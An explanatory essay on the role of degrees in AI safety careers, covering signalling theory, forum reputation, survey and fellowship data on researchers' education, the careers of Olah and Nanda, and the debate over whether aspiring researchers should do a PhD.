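# Degrees, dropouts and non-degree routes into AI safety work

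## What counts as a credential in AI safety?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Its oldest technical problem is alignment, or making AI systems act in accordance with human values. The field is about 25 years old. For roughly its first decade, it consisted of one small non-profit, some mailing lists and blogs, and a few sympathetic academics. People in the field now work at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), non-profits, government institutes and university departments. All of these employers have to guess whether a candidate will do good work.

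A credential is a mark of competence that others can check without judging the work itself, such as a doctorate, a place on a selective fellowship, or a past job at a well-known company. In most sciences, the doctorate is the credential that counts. AI safety developed differently because many of its early researchers made their names by publishing on web forums, and people in the field still say that degrees count for little. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site by someone who left a doctorate in Germany, describes machine learning and AI safety as "very non-credentialist".

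### Skill, signal and permission

A degree can do three things for its holder. It can teach a skill, such as research taste, the ability to judge which ideas deserve the effort. Even the post that warns against the PhD says that doctoral students get unusual freedom to develop this slowly, by having ideas and watching them fail. A degree can also signal ability to employers, because less able people find it harder to obtain. And it can formally qualify someone for a job. According to the same post, anyone who wants to become a professor needs a doctorate, whatever the rest of the industry thinks of degrees.

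An employer who could see every applicant's ability perfectly would learn nothing from the signal a degree sends. The skill would be worth as much as before. The permission would also still matter, because a rule that reserves a post for people with doctorates excludes everyone else regardless of ability. Someone who says that degrees do not matter in AI safety may therefore be denying the value of the signal, the skill or the permission, and evidence against one does not refute the other two.

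Signalling is the least obvious of these. The classic account is the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays now and finds out later what the worker can do. In Spence's example, one kind of worker is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart at the interview. Both can buy education, which in this example teaches nothing of use to the employer. An amount *y* of education costs the less able worker *y* and the more able worker only *y*/2, where cost includes time and mental strain as well as fees.

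Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y*\*, is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Any education short of *y*\* or beyond it earns nothing extra, so each worker chooses between none and exactly *y*\*. The less able worker gets 1 without the education and 2 − *y*\* with it, and so goes without if *y*\* is greater than 1. The more able worker gets 1 without it and 2 − *y*\*/2 with it, and so gets the education if *y*\* is less than 2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the more able workers get the education, so the employer's belief turns out to be true and the next round of hiring goes the same way.

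Macmillan's *Figure 16.3 Education as a Signal on the Job Market* gives a textbook example in dollars. A year of college costs a low-productivity worker $50,000 and a high-productivity worker $25,000, and graduates of a four-year course earn a premium of $125,000. Four years cost the first worker $200,000, which is more than the premium, and the second $100,000, which is less, so only the second enrols. If the premium were $250,000, both would enrol, and an employer could not use the degree to tell them apart. If it were $90,000, neither would enrol. The degree separates the two workers only when the premium is more than the degree costs the high-productivity worker and less than it costs the low-productivity worker.

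The model has an uncomfortable side. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the workers equally well, so employers could ask for more and more education and learn nothing extra, at the expense of the able people who have to get it. It is even possible for everybody to lose. Suppose that half of the workers are of each kind and that *y*\* is 1.5. With no signalling at all, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With it, the less able get 1, and the more able get 2 minus the 0.75 they spent on education, or 1.25. (This assumes one job for everyone. Where able people are worth much more in some posts than in others, sorting them has a value of its own.)

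Spence also pointed out that a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others, because one ability may make it easier to acquire while another may not. There is a good example in the history of AI safety.

### The forum as a credential

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation from which the field grew. According to *Timeline of the rationality community*, it began in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name after 2012. Yudkowsky is self-taught. He did not attend high school and "never attended college", as Horgan put it in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of essays on reasoning and AI for a group blog, and in February 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog where others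 could write on these subjects too.

In his 2008 post *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky answered the complaint that nobody should believe him because he had no PhD. He argued that people disbelieved him first, for other reasons, and brought up the PhD afterwards. He had no PhD in human rationality either, but he said nobody complained when he wrote about that. The complaint came up only when he said something that sounded strange, such as that superintelligent machines were worth worrying about. He thought that if he earned the degree, the same people would ask him to come back with tenure. His example was Eric Drexler, who spent six years working out the technical details of his ideas on nanotechnology and got a doctorate for it. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, this didn't change the minds of the people who had told Drexler to get one.

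This is plausible as an argument about persuading the public, though it rests on one case described from a distance. It is much weaker as an argument that employers should ignore degrees, because an employer is deciding whether to hire a stranger, not whether to believe in superintelligence, and even weak evidence can help with a hiring decision. A commenter on the post similarly argued that whether a speaker has a PhD, and what people with PhDs say after reviewing the claims, can be relevant without being decisive.

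The institute recruited in Yudkowsky's spirit. In December 2009 it posted *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* on LessWrong. That summer, 15 of the site's users had gathered in a house in Santa Clara to work on the institute's projects. The call asked for people who got things done, seriously aspired to rationality and cared about existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or its prospects. A longer list of desirable extras included brilliance at mathematics or philosophy, web design skills and experience writing academic papers, but not a degree. Fellows received room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no other pay. In the comments, an 18-year-old who had recently dropped out of high school asked what to learn in order to be useful. The organiser did not mention university, and recommended practising weighing evidence, studying a subject such as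 mathematics or programming, developing people skills and getting into the habit of finishing things.

But the institute still wanted a quick sign of talent after dropping its degree requirement. In the same thread, Yudkowsky wrote that mentioning the International Math Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, would help to get his attention. An olympiad result is a credential in the full sense, because anyone can check it without reading the holder's mathematics.

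LessWrong gave strangers a way to earn a credential. A newcomer posts an argument, perhaps under a pseudonym. Other users criticize it in the comments, and the replies show whether the author understands objections and can concede a point. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the site adds up the votes each user receives into a score called karma. After a year or two, anyone can read the author's full record of posts and replies, including the mistakes.

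In October 2018 the team behind LessWrong made part of this close to a formal procedure. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) introduced a separate site for technical alignment research, to replace an older MIRI forum. Everything members post there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone may comment, and members can promote an outsider's post or comment from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. LessWrong shows a second karma score specific to Alignment Forum members, alongside the general one. When members often promote a user's contributions and give that user a good deal of karma, the system automatically recommends the user to the moderators for membership. Habryka wanted newcomers to be able to prove themselves while specialists kept a space for specialist discussion.

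Forum membership remained restricted. *Welcome and FAQ*, a later guide to the site, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post without review. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder also pays for much of the field, would-be members must first win "significant trust" from existing ones, and the moderators do not count a job in alignment as sufficient.

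An employer who reads a candidate's posts is judging the work itself, while one who looks at the karma score or the fact of membership is using a credential. Forum reputation, the standing that people earn through posts and comments, was always a mixture of the two. It passed Spence's test reasonably well for clear thinking, because someone who thinks clearly can fairly quickly write an argument that survives hostile comments, and someone who doesn't may never manage it. As long as the job consisted of thinking about hypothetical machines and writing down the result, earning a reputation on the forum was nearly the same activity as doing the job.

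The trail of posts gave little evidence that the author could keep an experiment going for months, through broken code and results that made no sense, or work to someone else's plan in a team. The comments were good, but they did not replace peer review, because commenters read what interests them and nobody has to check the tedious parts. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. Transformer, citing his 2023 account, reports three common answers, one of which was that they did not know how to write such papers.

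Forum reputation also measured belonging to the community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of the community, identifies four practices that hold it together: forecasting, research, prize competitions, and community-building through web forums and career advice. If that is right, a high score partly reflects that the author shares the voters' concerns. Such a score counts for little outside the community. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) records that one machine-learning researcher took an early text of Yudkowsky's for the work of a crank.

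### The work moves to machine learning

Meanwhile, AI safety work changed. In the early 2010s people who wanted to work on alignment began to find jobs at companies such as DeepMind, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at the University of California, Berkeley. Language models then gave researchers something to experiment on. Less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics processors was enough to train one; by 2025, according to Transformer, a frontier model took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the safety work moved to the companies that had this hardware, or to non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which have more resources than a university laboratory and move faster. Governments also set up institutes. Paul Christiano has worked in three of these settings. He worked at OpenAI, founded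 the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and later led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The main technical jobs differ in how much of the research direction the holder sets. A research engineer builds and runs a project's experiments and software. A research lead chooses the questions and directs others in answering them. Many research scientists fall in between, with projects of their own but no team. Governance researchers study laws, standards and company policies, while professors teach and supervise as well as do research. The field also employs people in operations, communications, grant-making and field-building (recruiting and training newcomers).

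The purpose of a degree depends on the role. An engineer can demonstrate the relevant skill in an afternoon by writing code, so employers have less need of a degree as evidence. A research lead's judgement takes years to demonstrate, so employers depend more on whatever signals they have. A professor needs a doctorate to be eligible for the job. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* suggests that in governance a doctorate lends credibility with people outside the field, who are often the people the work has to convince.

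Credentials in AI safety are also affected by researchers' timelines, which matter in hardly any other field. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI can do most of the work that people do, or most AI research, and short timelines put this within a few years. A PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country. A student who expects the decisive period to come in three years would spend all the time until then earning a credential to use afterwards, while one who expects it in thirty gives up little. The same reasoning works against slower forms of publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Short timelines therefore favour evidence that an employer can check quickly, such as a post, a test or a recommendation from a friend. This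 argument depends on the timeline estimate, and researchers disagree widely about timelines.

People in AI safety say that degrees do not matter. Most of the people they hire hold good ones, and many hold doctorates.

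## How many AI safety researchers lack a PhD or a degree?

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so every figure for their education comes from a partial count. The available counts cover the technical staff of one company, the researchers around one conference, and the applicants and alumni of one fellowship. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022.

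People also use "without a degree" for very different situations. A researcher with no PhD may have a master's from a famous university or be in the fourth year of a doctorate. A 20-year-old undergraduate has no degree yet but will probably have one at 22. Someone who never went to university, or who left for good, has no degree and isn't going to get one. Only this last case tells us much about whether the field will accept people without degrees, and surveys handle it worst.

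### Working researchers

In the most recent survey to record degrees, *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics about their education and their views on studies with human subjects. Of the 93, 41 had a PhD (44%) and another 22 were working on one (24%). Seventeen had a master's degree or were taking one (18%), and the remaining 13 had gone no further than a bachelor's degree, finished or not (14%). So 56% did not have a PhD, but only 32% neither had one nor were working on one.

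These figures probably overstate how common doctorates are in AI safety. The researchers recruited mainly from attendees of an academic-leaning conference who had published at least one paper or held a senior position, and they used Google Scholar to find other people who had written influential papers. As a result, 71% of the respondents worked or studied at universities. Only seven came from industry and two described themselves as engineers, although much of the technical work now happens at companies. The sample also covers more than most people in the field mean by AI safety. Of the 93 respondents, 32 worked mainly on technical research, and the others worked on governance, philosophy or the social effects of AI.

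We can't learn anything about people with no degree from the survey, because the lowest answer was "Bachelor's (current or completed)". A first-year student and someone who graduated ten years ago would have ticked the same box, and none of the options was accurate for a dropout.

For the companies, the best evidence comes from recruitment copy. According to a January 2026 copy of Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the technical staff have PhDs, but "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college". The PhD figure is useful because Anthropic is one of the largest employers in the field, and it implies that about half of its technical staff don't have doctorates. But it covers everyone in a technical job, including people who train models or run servers, and the share among safety researchers could be well above or below the average. About half of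 the technical staff also had no experience of machine learning before they joined, so some of the doctorates may well be in other subjects.

The second half is much weaker. It can't be converted into a percentage, because "plenty" could mean ten people or a hundred, and the "colleagues" might not be technical staff. The page is also meant to persuade people to apply, including those whom a list of degrees might put off. Still, the claim is unlikely to be outright false, since employees would notice.

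Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher*, an older set of interviews, points the other way. Every researcher interviewed had studied a science, engineering or mathematics subject at college, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had left PhD programmes, and almost all of the others had finished a PhD or were doing one. One reader found the share of doctorates suspiciously high and checked staff lists and LinkedIn profiles. By that count, only one of eight research staff at Redwood Research had ever started a PhD, as had five of eleven at MIRI and half of those at the Alignment Research Center. The reader conceded that the share at these organisations might be unusually low. The numbers are tiny and out of date, but they show how much the answer depends on the sample. Doctorates are more common among established researchers chosen for interviews than at small non-profits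 that hire engineers.

### Newcomers

Better figures exist for people entering the field because MATS, a research fellowship that began as ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, has recorded its participants' education for years. Fellows spend some months doing AI safety research under an experienced mentor. The programme is large for a small field, with about 120 fellows in a recent cohort.

Of the 63 people MATS admitted from 429 applicants for winter 2023–24, two (3%) had no college education, according to its retrospective. Another 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college, 30% had at most a master's or were studying for one, and 28% had a PhD or were studying for one.

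These categories mix finished and unfinished degrees, but other figures in the retrospective help to separate them. Only 10% of the cohort had finished a PhD, so the other 18% in the PhD category were partway through one. Altogether 48% were studying for a degree, which leaves 30% on bachelor's or master's courses. The master's category made up 30% of the cohort, and 17% had a master's as their highest qualification, so at least 13% must have been on master's courses. That leaves at most ten or eleven undergraduates. There were at least four, because MATS mentions four who would otherwise have spent the winter on alignment research with a different mentor.

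In this cohort of 63, nine in ten people had no PhD, between four and eleven had no degree yet, and two had never been to college. Adding the undergraduates to those two would give a figure several times as large, which could make the field sound open to people without degrees.

MATS told prospective applicants that the ideal candidate had experience of technical research "at a postgraduate level", in a subject such as computer science, mathematics or physics. Some mentors would accept engineering experience instead, and MATS encouraged people who fell short to apply anyway. It didn't ask for a postgraduate degree, but most people get that level of research experience while studying for one.

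Fellows are not yet established researchers, and some of them leave the field. A 2024 MATS survey of alumni comes closer to representing working researchers. It covered the first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. At the time, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. The respondents were mostly junior researchers, and 80% had no PhD. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of them, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. These shares add up to 100%, so either almost no alumni without a degree replied or the survey did not record them separately.

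Those figures are out of date, because they describe people who entered the field before it roughly doubled in size. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, but its summary of the results covers employers, publications and funding, with no breakdown by degree.

More recent figures for applicants come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, one page of an unsigned working analysis hosted outside MATS's own site. The front page of the analysis, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026. The analysis uses the programme's application records, but it is not a finished publication and contains at least one serious mistake. The table below gives its figures for completed applications. Cohort 6.0 ran in the summer of 2024 and cohort 10.0 in the summer of 2026.

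| Cohort | Applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

From cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% (about 240 people) to 28% (about 360), while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% (about 520) to 35% (about 450). In the text under the table, the author mistakenly reverses the trend for these four cohorts, writing that applicants are becoming less formally credentialed, with a growing bachelor's share and a shrinking doctoral one.

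The table omits applicants whose education level is missing from the records. In the 10.0 cohort, that was about a quarter of applicants, or some 550 people, so the listed shares add up to only 75%. The doctoral share appears to fall from 28% to 8% in that cohort, which may have misled the author. The true share was 8% if none of the 550 were at doctoral level and 33% if all of them were, so the 10.0 figures do not show whether the trend continued.

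Even the sound part of the trend is hard to interpret, because the table has a single doctoral category with no separate figure for people who are still studying. Most of the fellows whom MATS placed in that category in the 2023–24 cohort were still doctoral students. A rise of eight points could therefore come from students who want to switch to AI safety before they finish, rather than from people with finished PhDs. The figures also describe applicants, not the people who were accepted.

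The share of applications from people with no college stayed at 2% from cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0, or between 18 and 29 applications per cohort. The share among those admitted in 2023–24 was close to this, at 3%, but that was only two people, so the similarity may be due to chance.

If 2 or 3% of the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety had no college education, that would be 12 to 18 people. At Anthropic's rate, about 300, or half, would have no PhD. The first estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because it is based on fellowship applicants rather than people with jobs in the field, and because "no college" may leave out people who started university and dropped out. It is unclear where dropouts belong in MATS's categories, and the Anthropic colleagues who "never went to college" do not include them. Even if the estimate were tripled, people without a degree would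 make up less than a tenth of the technical field.

### Which universities?

People also commonly believe that AI safety researchers went to elite universities. This is probably right, but the evidence is indirect because none of the surveys above reports which universities people attended.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, ranks organisations by the number of AI safety articles they produce. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford lead. Tsinghua University in Beijing is fifth, and the rest of the top ten are American. When only highly cited articles are counted, Carnegie Mellon ranks first, and Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences enter the top ten.

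This ranking shows where authors work. For Stanford or Oxford, that is often also where they studied, because many authors at a university are its own students. An author at Google may have studied anywhere or not at all. A ranking of articles also favours people at universities, who write articles for a living. Among the alumni who answered MATS's survey in 2024, the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, and a database of research articles is likely to miss most of those. The ranking therefore shows that a few famous institutions produce much of the academic literature, as in many sciences, but we can learn little from it about the education of an engineer at a non-profit.

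The remaining evidence is anecdotal. The alumni MATS quotes include a first-year graduate student at Oxford and a doctoral student at Imperial College London, and the best-known researcher without a PhD went to Cambridge. Examples of researchers from prestigious universities are easy to collect, and counterexamples are much harder to find. That is some evidence of a pattern, but it may also reflect whom people choose to quote.

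### Olah and Nanda

Two people often come up in arguments about degrees in AI safety, and both lead research on interpretability, the attempt to find out what is going on inside neural networks. One of them, Olah, describes this as reverse engineering the networks into algorithms people can understand.

Chris Olah has no degree. He explained why in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. As a teenager in Toronto he belonged to HackLab, a shared workshop for people interested in technology. When the G20 summit came to the city, another member recorded where temporary security cameras were going up. Police raided the man's house, found a hobby chemistry and electronics lab, and decided he was making bombs. Olah, then in his first year at university, started going to the bail hearings to take notes and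 help the family, and took the next year off to attend the trial full time. The man was innocent of all charges, and Olah never went back to his degree.

(The interviewer puts his departure in 2009. That cannot be right, because the G20 met in Toronto in June 2010. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Who is Chris Olah?*, has him studying mathematics at the University of Toronto for about a year and leaving around 2011, which fits the rest of the story better.)

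In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 to people under 20 to pursue their own projects instead of a degree. He told people he could always return to university after two years. He thought the money mattered less than the endorsement. Adults who had disapproved of his plans "totally came around" once an outside body had backed them. As a credential, the fellowship gave him some of what other people get from a degree.

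Olah joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as an intern in 2015 and later became a research scientist there. He led the interpretability team at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, then co-founded Anthropic, where he leads interpretability research. He also produced work that anybody could inspect, including a blog that drew millions of readers. He was second author of the 2015 article that introduced DeepDream, the psychedelic pictures that Google researchers made with an image-recognition network. He attributes many of his early contributions to an unusual combination of skills in art and machine learning. Others were better artists or knew more about machine learning, but for a while he may have been the best in the world at drawing explanations of it.

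Chris Olah's career shows that Google and OpenAI were willing to give someone with no degree a research job, and later a team to run. It is poor evidence about anyone's chances today, because he started on interpretability when, as he put it, only "a pretty small set of people" cared about it, so he had little competition from doctoral graduates. His position at Anthropic is also weak evidence of what employers will accept, since he helped found the company. The same is true of Yudkowsky's position at MIRI.

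People often email Olah to ask whether they should go to university. He thinks almost all of them should, because few have the discipline to work hard for years without anyone making them. His test is whether a person has already finished a large project of their own just because they wanted to. He also says that someone has to fund this way of living.

Neel Nanda is a different case, though people often mention the two together. According to *Neel Nanda on Leading a Google DeepMind Team at 26*, a summary of another 80,000 Hours interview, he has no PhD and leads Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms in detail. He has a mathematics degree from Cambridge, which gives employers a strong, quick sign of mathematical ability. Running a research team at 26 without a PhD is still unusual, since many future research leads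 are students at that age. Nanda also chooses other researchers. Newcomers who wanted him as their MATS mentor in 2023–24 took a month-long remote course that ended in a short research project, which informed the decision to admit them.

Nanda's education is much closer to the norm than Olah's. In MATS's figures, the typical entrant has a bachelor's or master's degree but no doctorate, and Nanda is an extremely successful member of that group. He leads a team and has no PhD, which supports the claim that a PhD is optional for a strong graduate, but not the similar-sounding claim that a degree is optional.

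Some less famous researchers are also hard to classify. One of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey was about to join Anthropic to work on model organisms, which are AI models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. This person planned to pause a PhD "for the foreseeable future". Bo and colleagues' questionnaire would have had no option for a paused PhD either.

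## Should an aspiring AI safety researcher do a PhD?

Most people who enter technical AI safety have a bachelor's or master's degree but no PhD, so many have to decide whether to get one. The people who advise them disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Hardly any think an engineer needs a PhD or a professor can do without one. They disagree about whether research leads need one, and about whether a student who starts now will finish in time to be useful.

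### Learning to choose research questions

Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and runs the alignment non-profit FAR.AI, is the best-known advocate of doing a PhD. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024 or earlier), Gleave, Ortega and McGowan acknowledge that most jobs in the field don't require one. They say that someone who wants to be an excellent engineer will learn faster on a good engineering team, and that a PhD is of limited use in operations, communications or field-building. But they think the field has too few research leads, and that the alternatives to a PhD usually train people much worse for that job.

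One argument for doing a PhD is that students get faster feedback on their research ideas. A research lead has to think of ideas and predict which ones will work. Testing an idea can take six months, so a person working alone gets about two lessons a year. An experienced supervisor can often see at once whether an idea is promising and explain why, so a student who brings a new idea every week gets a lesson every week. The student learns to predict the supervisor's judgement, then that of other professors and senior students, and eventually has good reasons to disagree with them. A PhD also provides three to five years of funding, enough to try two or more risky lines of research.

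Independent researchers have the same freedom but usually no mentor, and Gleave and colleagues think most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Engineers at frontier labs have managers, but they mostly carry out ideas someone else chose. Alignment non-profits often have fixed agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to teach. The post recommends starting in such a job for a year or two, though it warns that dropping from an industry salary to a student's income feels much worse than living on that income straight after college.

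The post's only evidence on how these routes turn out is that most research leads at the labs seem to have PhDs. One example is Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who, according to Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, did a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning from 2020 to 2023 and then started Apollo. But doctoral programmes select people who are already promising researchers, and a PhD has long been the usual way into a research job, so most research leads would have one even if the training had added nothing.

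*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a later post that recommends Gleave's for the other side of the argument, gives a very different account of the feedback students get. Its author, who left a doctorate in Germany, says that students learn whether a project worked only long after finishing it, when a conference accepts the paper or somebody uses the result. They may see their supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert in their area. A company or non-profit usually offers more meetings with a manager, and a team to learn from. The post cites Olah and Nanda, the interpretability leads at Anthropic and Google, as evidence that people can get far without a graduate degree.

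Both accounts of feedback can be true. A student hears the supervisor's opinion within a week but learns the outcome of the project after a year, and the opinion is useful only if the supervisor can predict the outcome. One meeting a week is more than the minimum that Gleave and colleagues recommend, so the disagreement is about the quality of supervision rather than the amount. Quality varies enormously between supervisors, and the former student concedes that learning depends above all on having a great mentor, wherever that mentor works.

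The two posts also agree about what a PhD fails to teach. Gleave thinks it trains people very well to predict whether a project will succeed, but hardly at all to judge whether success would matter for safety. The former student saw academics invent a problem, convince themselves that it was important and spend years on it, while people inside companies heard about the urgent problems immediately. Gleave suggests that students learn this judgment at safety conferences, in internships or at shared offices where safety researchers work. A commenter with a doctorate in cognitive psychology was less hopeful, and guessed that students spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes.

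Readers of Gleave's post also argued about who else could do the training. One thought that only universities could produce good researchers in large numbers over the next few years. Another offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities would. Research fellowships such as MATS often provide weekly mentoring too, though for months rather than years.

### Supervisors and mental health

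Gleave's harshest critic in the comments wrote that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward writing that sounds clever instead of explaining, and sometimes give students reasons to commit fraud. The critic thought almost any other job would be better preparation unless the supervisor did honest, clear research.

A defender of the PhD answered that even a mediocre supervisor teaches students useful habits, such as comparing a new method with a simple one, repeating an experiment from several random starting points, and reporting how uncertain the result is. The defender often found these steps missing from AI safety research by people who had neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher. Students also learn from labmates, postdocs and reviewers. Nobody in the argument tested the claim about habits, which could be done by comparing how often safety papers by people with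 and without doctorates report confidence intervals.

A famous supervisor may be no better at teaching than a lesser-known one. Milanfar, in *The Prestige Flywheel*, describes well-known academics who also hold a position at a large technology company. They offer students inside information, important problems and connections instead of their time, and students accept because the name on their CV is worth more to them than a year of close discussion. These students get a strong signal but much less of the weekly feedback that Gleave's argument depends on.

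The former student found doctoral work damaging, saw the same happen to others, and says studies support this impression. Students often work alone on hard problems with little structure and wait months for good news. They can lose a project because a reviewer dislikes it or another group publishes first. Gleave and colleagues don't dispute this, and call graduate students' mental health "notoriously bad". But they think much of the strain comes from open-ended research itself and would persist outside university. They suspect that independent researchers, and staff at some alignment non-profits, may be just as badly off, while people in structured jobs with good managers are often happier.

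If they are right, a person who would be content as an engineer has a good reason to avoid a PhD, and a person determined to lead research has a much weaker one. Personal accounts make this difficult to settle. Gleave enjoyed his doctorate and the former student quit, which mostly shows that both outcomes happen. Both recommend asking a supervisor's current students what the supervisor is like before accepting an offer. Gleave also points out that the best option on one path is usually far better than a typical option on another, so an engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

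### Access to large models

A doctoral student cannot train a frontier model because universities lack the computing power, and usually cannot study the internals of one because companies keep them private. According to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, an analysis from the University of Chicago, few academic institutions can cover the fixed costs of modern AI research. Bhalgat, in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, estimates that training one large model for images and text costs more than most academic labs spend on research in a year.

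How much limited computing power matters depends on the topic. When a reader of *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* asked whether only the richest companies could still do useful research, someone replied that computing power is "a medium-sized deal". An academic can show that an idea works on a model with seven billion parameters, small by industry standards, and then has to hope that a company will like the result enough to try it at full scale. Interpretability, benchmarks, theory and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) need less computing power. University labs can also afford to run existing large models or retrain them slightly. Even so, the respondent had regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power.

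Bhalgat, who says he benefited hugely from his own PhD, lists examining models' alignment among the subjects that still suit a university, along with benchmark design and theory. So the shortage is a weaker objection to a doctorate in safety than to one in building more capable models. Some universities hire specifically for safety research. *4 PhD Positions in AI Safety*, a notice with a November 2025 deadline, advertised salaried posts at the University of Stuttgart for research on deception in advanced models and on whether such models recognise their own situation. The contracts ran for two years at most, which is shorter than most doctorates.

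### Applying now and leaving later

Applying for a PhD does not commit someone to doing one. Chughtai (2024), in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, addressed people who had recently finished a fellowship and had no firm plans, and argued only that they should apply. Applications for September 2025 were due by about December 2024, so applicants would have most of a year to decide. People who missed the deadline would have to wait until September 2026 to start. Each application cost around $80. Chughtai guessed that applying would take at least a few days, and up to a few weeks for someone applying carefully to many places.

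Commenters disagreed about how much time it takes to apply for a PhD. One asked two chatbots, which estimated 37 to 59 hours for a single application, spread over four to six weeks. Another called those figures wildly high, having once applied to machine-learning programmes in two weeks and received an offer. The hardest part to hurry is finding three people to write references, and an applicant without research experience may not have three. Good programmes are also competitive. One commenter put the acceptance rate at some British doctoral training centres at about 10%, so applying doesn't guarantee the option of doing a PhD.

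Chughtai adds that a student who gets a better offer, or comes to believe that time is short, can leave, though this may upset the supervisor and make academics warier of the next applicant from AI safety. The former student in Germany started with this plan, promising to reconsider after a while, and did leave. But the option to leave is worth much less to the many students who, the same post warns, ought to quit but never do because quitting feels like failing and letting people down.

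Employers also give students reasons to leave. The head of computer science at the University of Chicago told Fortune (2025) that a doctoral student with no professional experience had dropped out to take a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. He said there was no reason to force students to continue if they could get the job they wanted before finishing. Fortune interviewed professors and department heads at four American universities for *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), and they disagreed about whether such offers were draining academic labs of talent. Finishing can pay well too. The same article reported that some new PhDs with no professional experience were getting salaries once reserved for directors and executives.

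Some of the best reasons for a PhD have little to do with training. One critic of *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* called it the easiest research funding to get without already having a doctorate. Chughtai thinks it is more stable than a series of short grants for independent research, and a commenter recommended American universities as one of the easiest routes to long-term permission to work in the United States. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also gives a reason to do one. A student who takes a university place may displace someone with no interest in safety, and so add a researcher to the field, whereas a safety organisation that loses an applicant will probably hire someone else who cares about safety.

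Chughtai and the former student give opposite descriptions of the job market, but they are mostly talking about different employers. The former student says that people in machine learning and AI safety are judged by their work. Chughtai says that "the world is credentialist", especially large organisations that cannot assess technical ability themselves, such as government agencies. In another forum discussion, an independent researcher who had avoided a PhD, partly because of the pay, wrote that the lower prestige of not having one might get in the way of some plans.

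### Do timelines decide the question?

Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (2023) that the right choice depends so heavily on the person, the supervisor and the topic that a student learns more by examining those than by studying AI forecasts.

He also thought that students misread the forecasts. At the time, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a median date of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. This means they saw a 50% chance that AGI would exist by then, but they gave the year 2027 itself only 7%. They gave a 9% chance that AGI already existed and a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. If work done after AGI is worthless, work done now could matter in 91% of cases and work done after a six-year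 delay in 41%, which is about 45% as many. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it made a person a little more than twice as useful.

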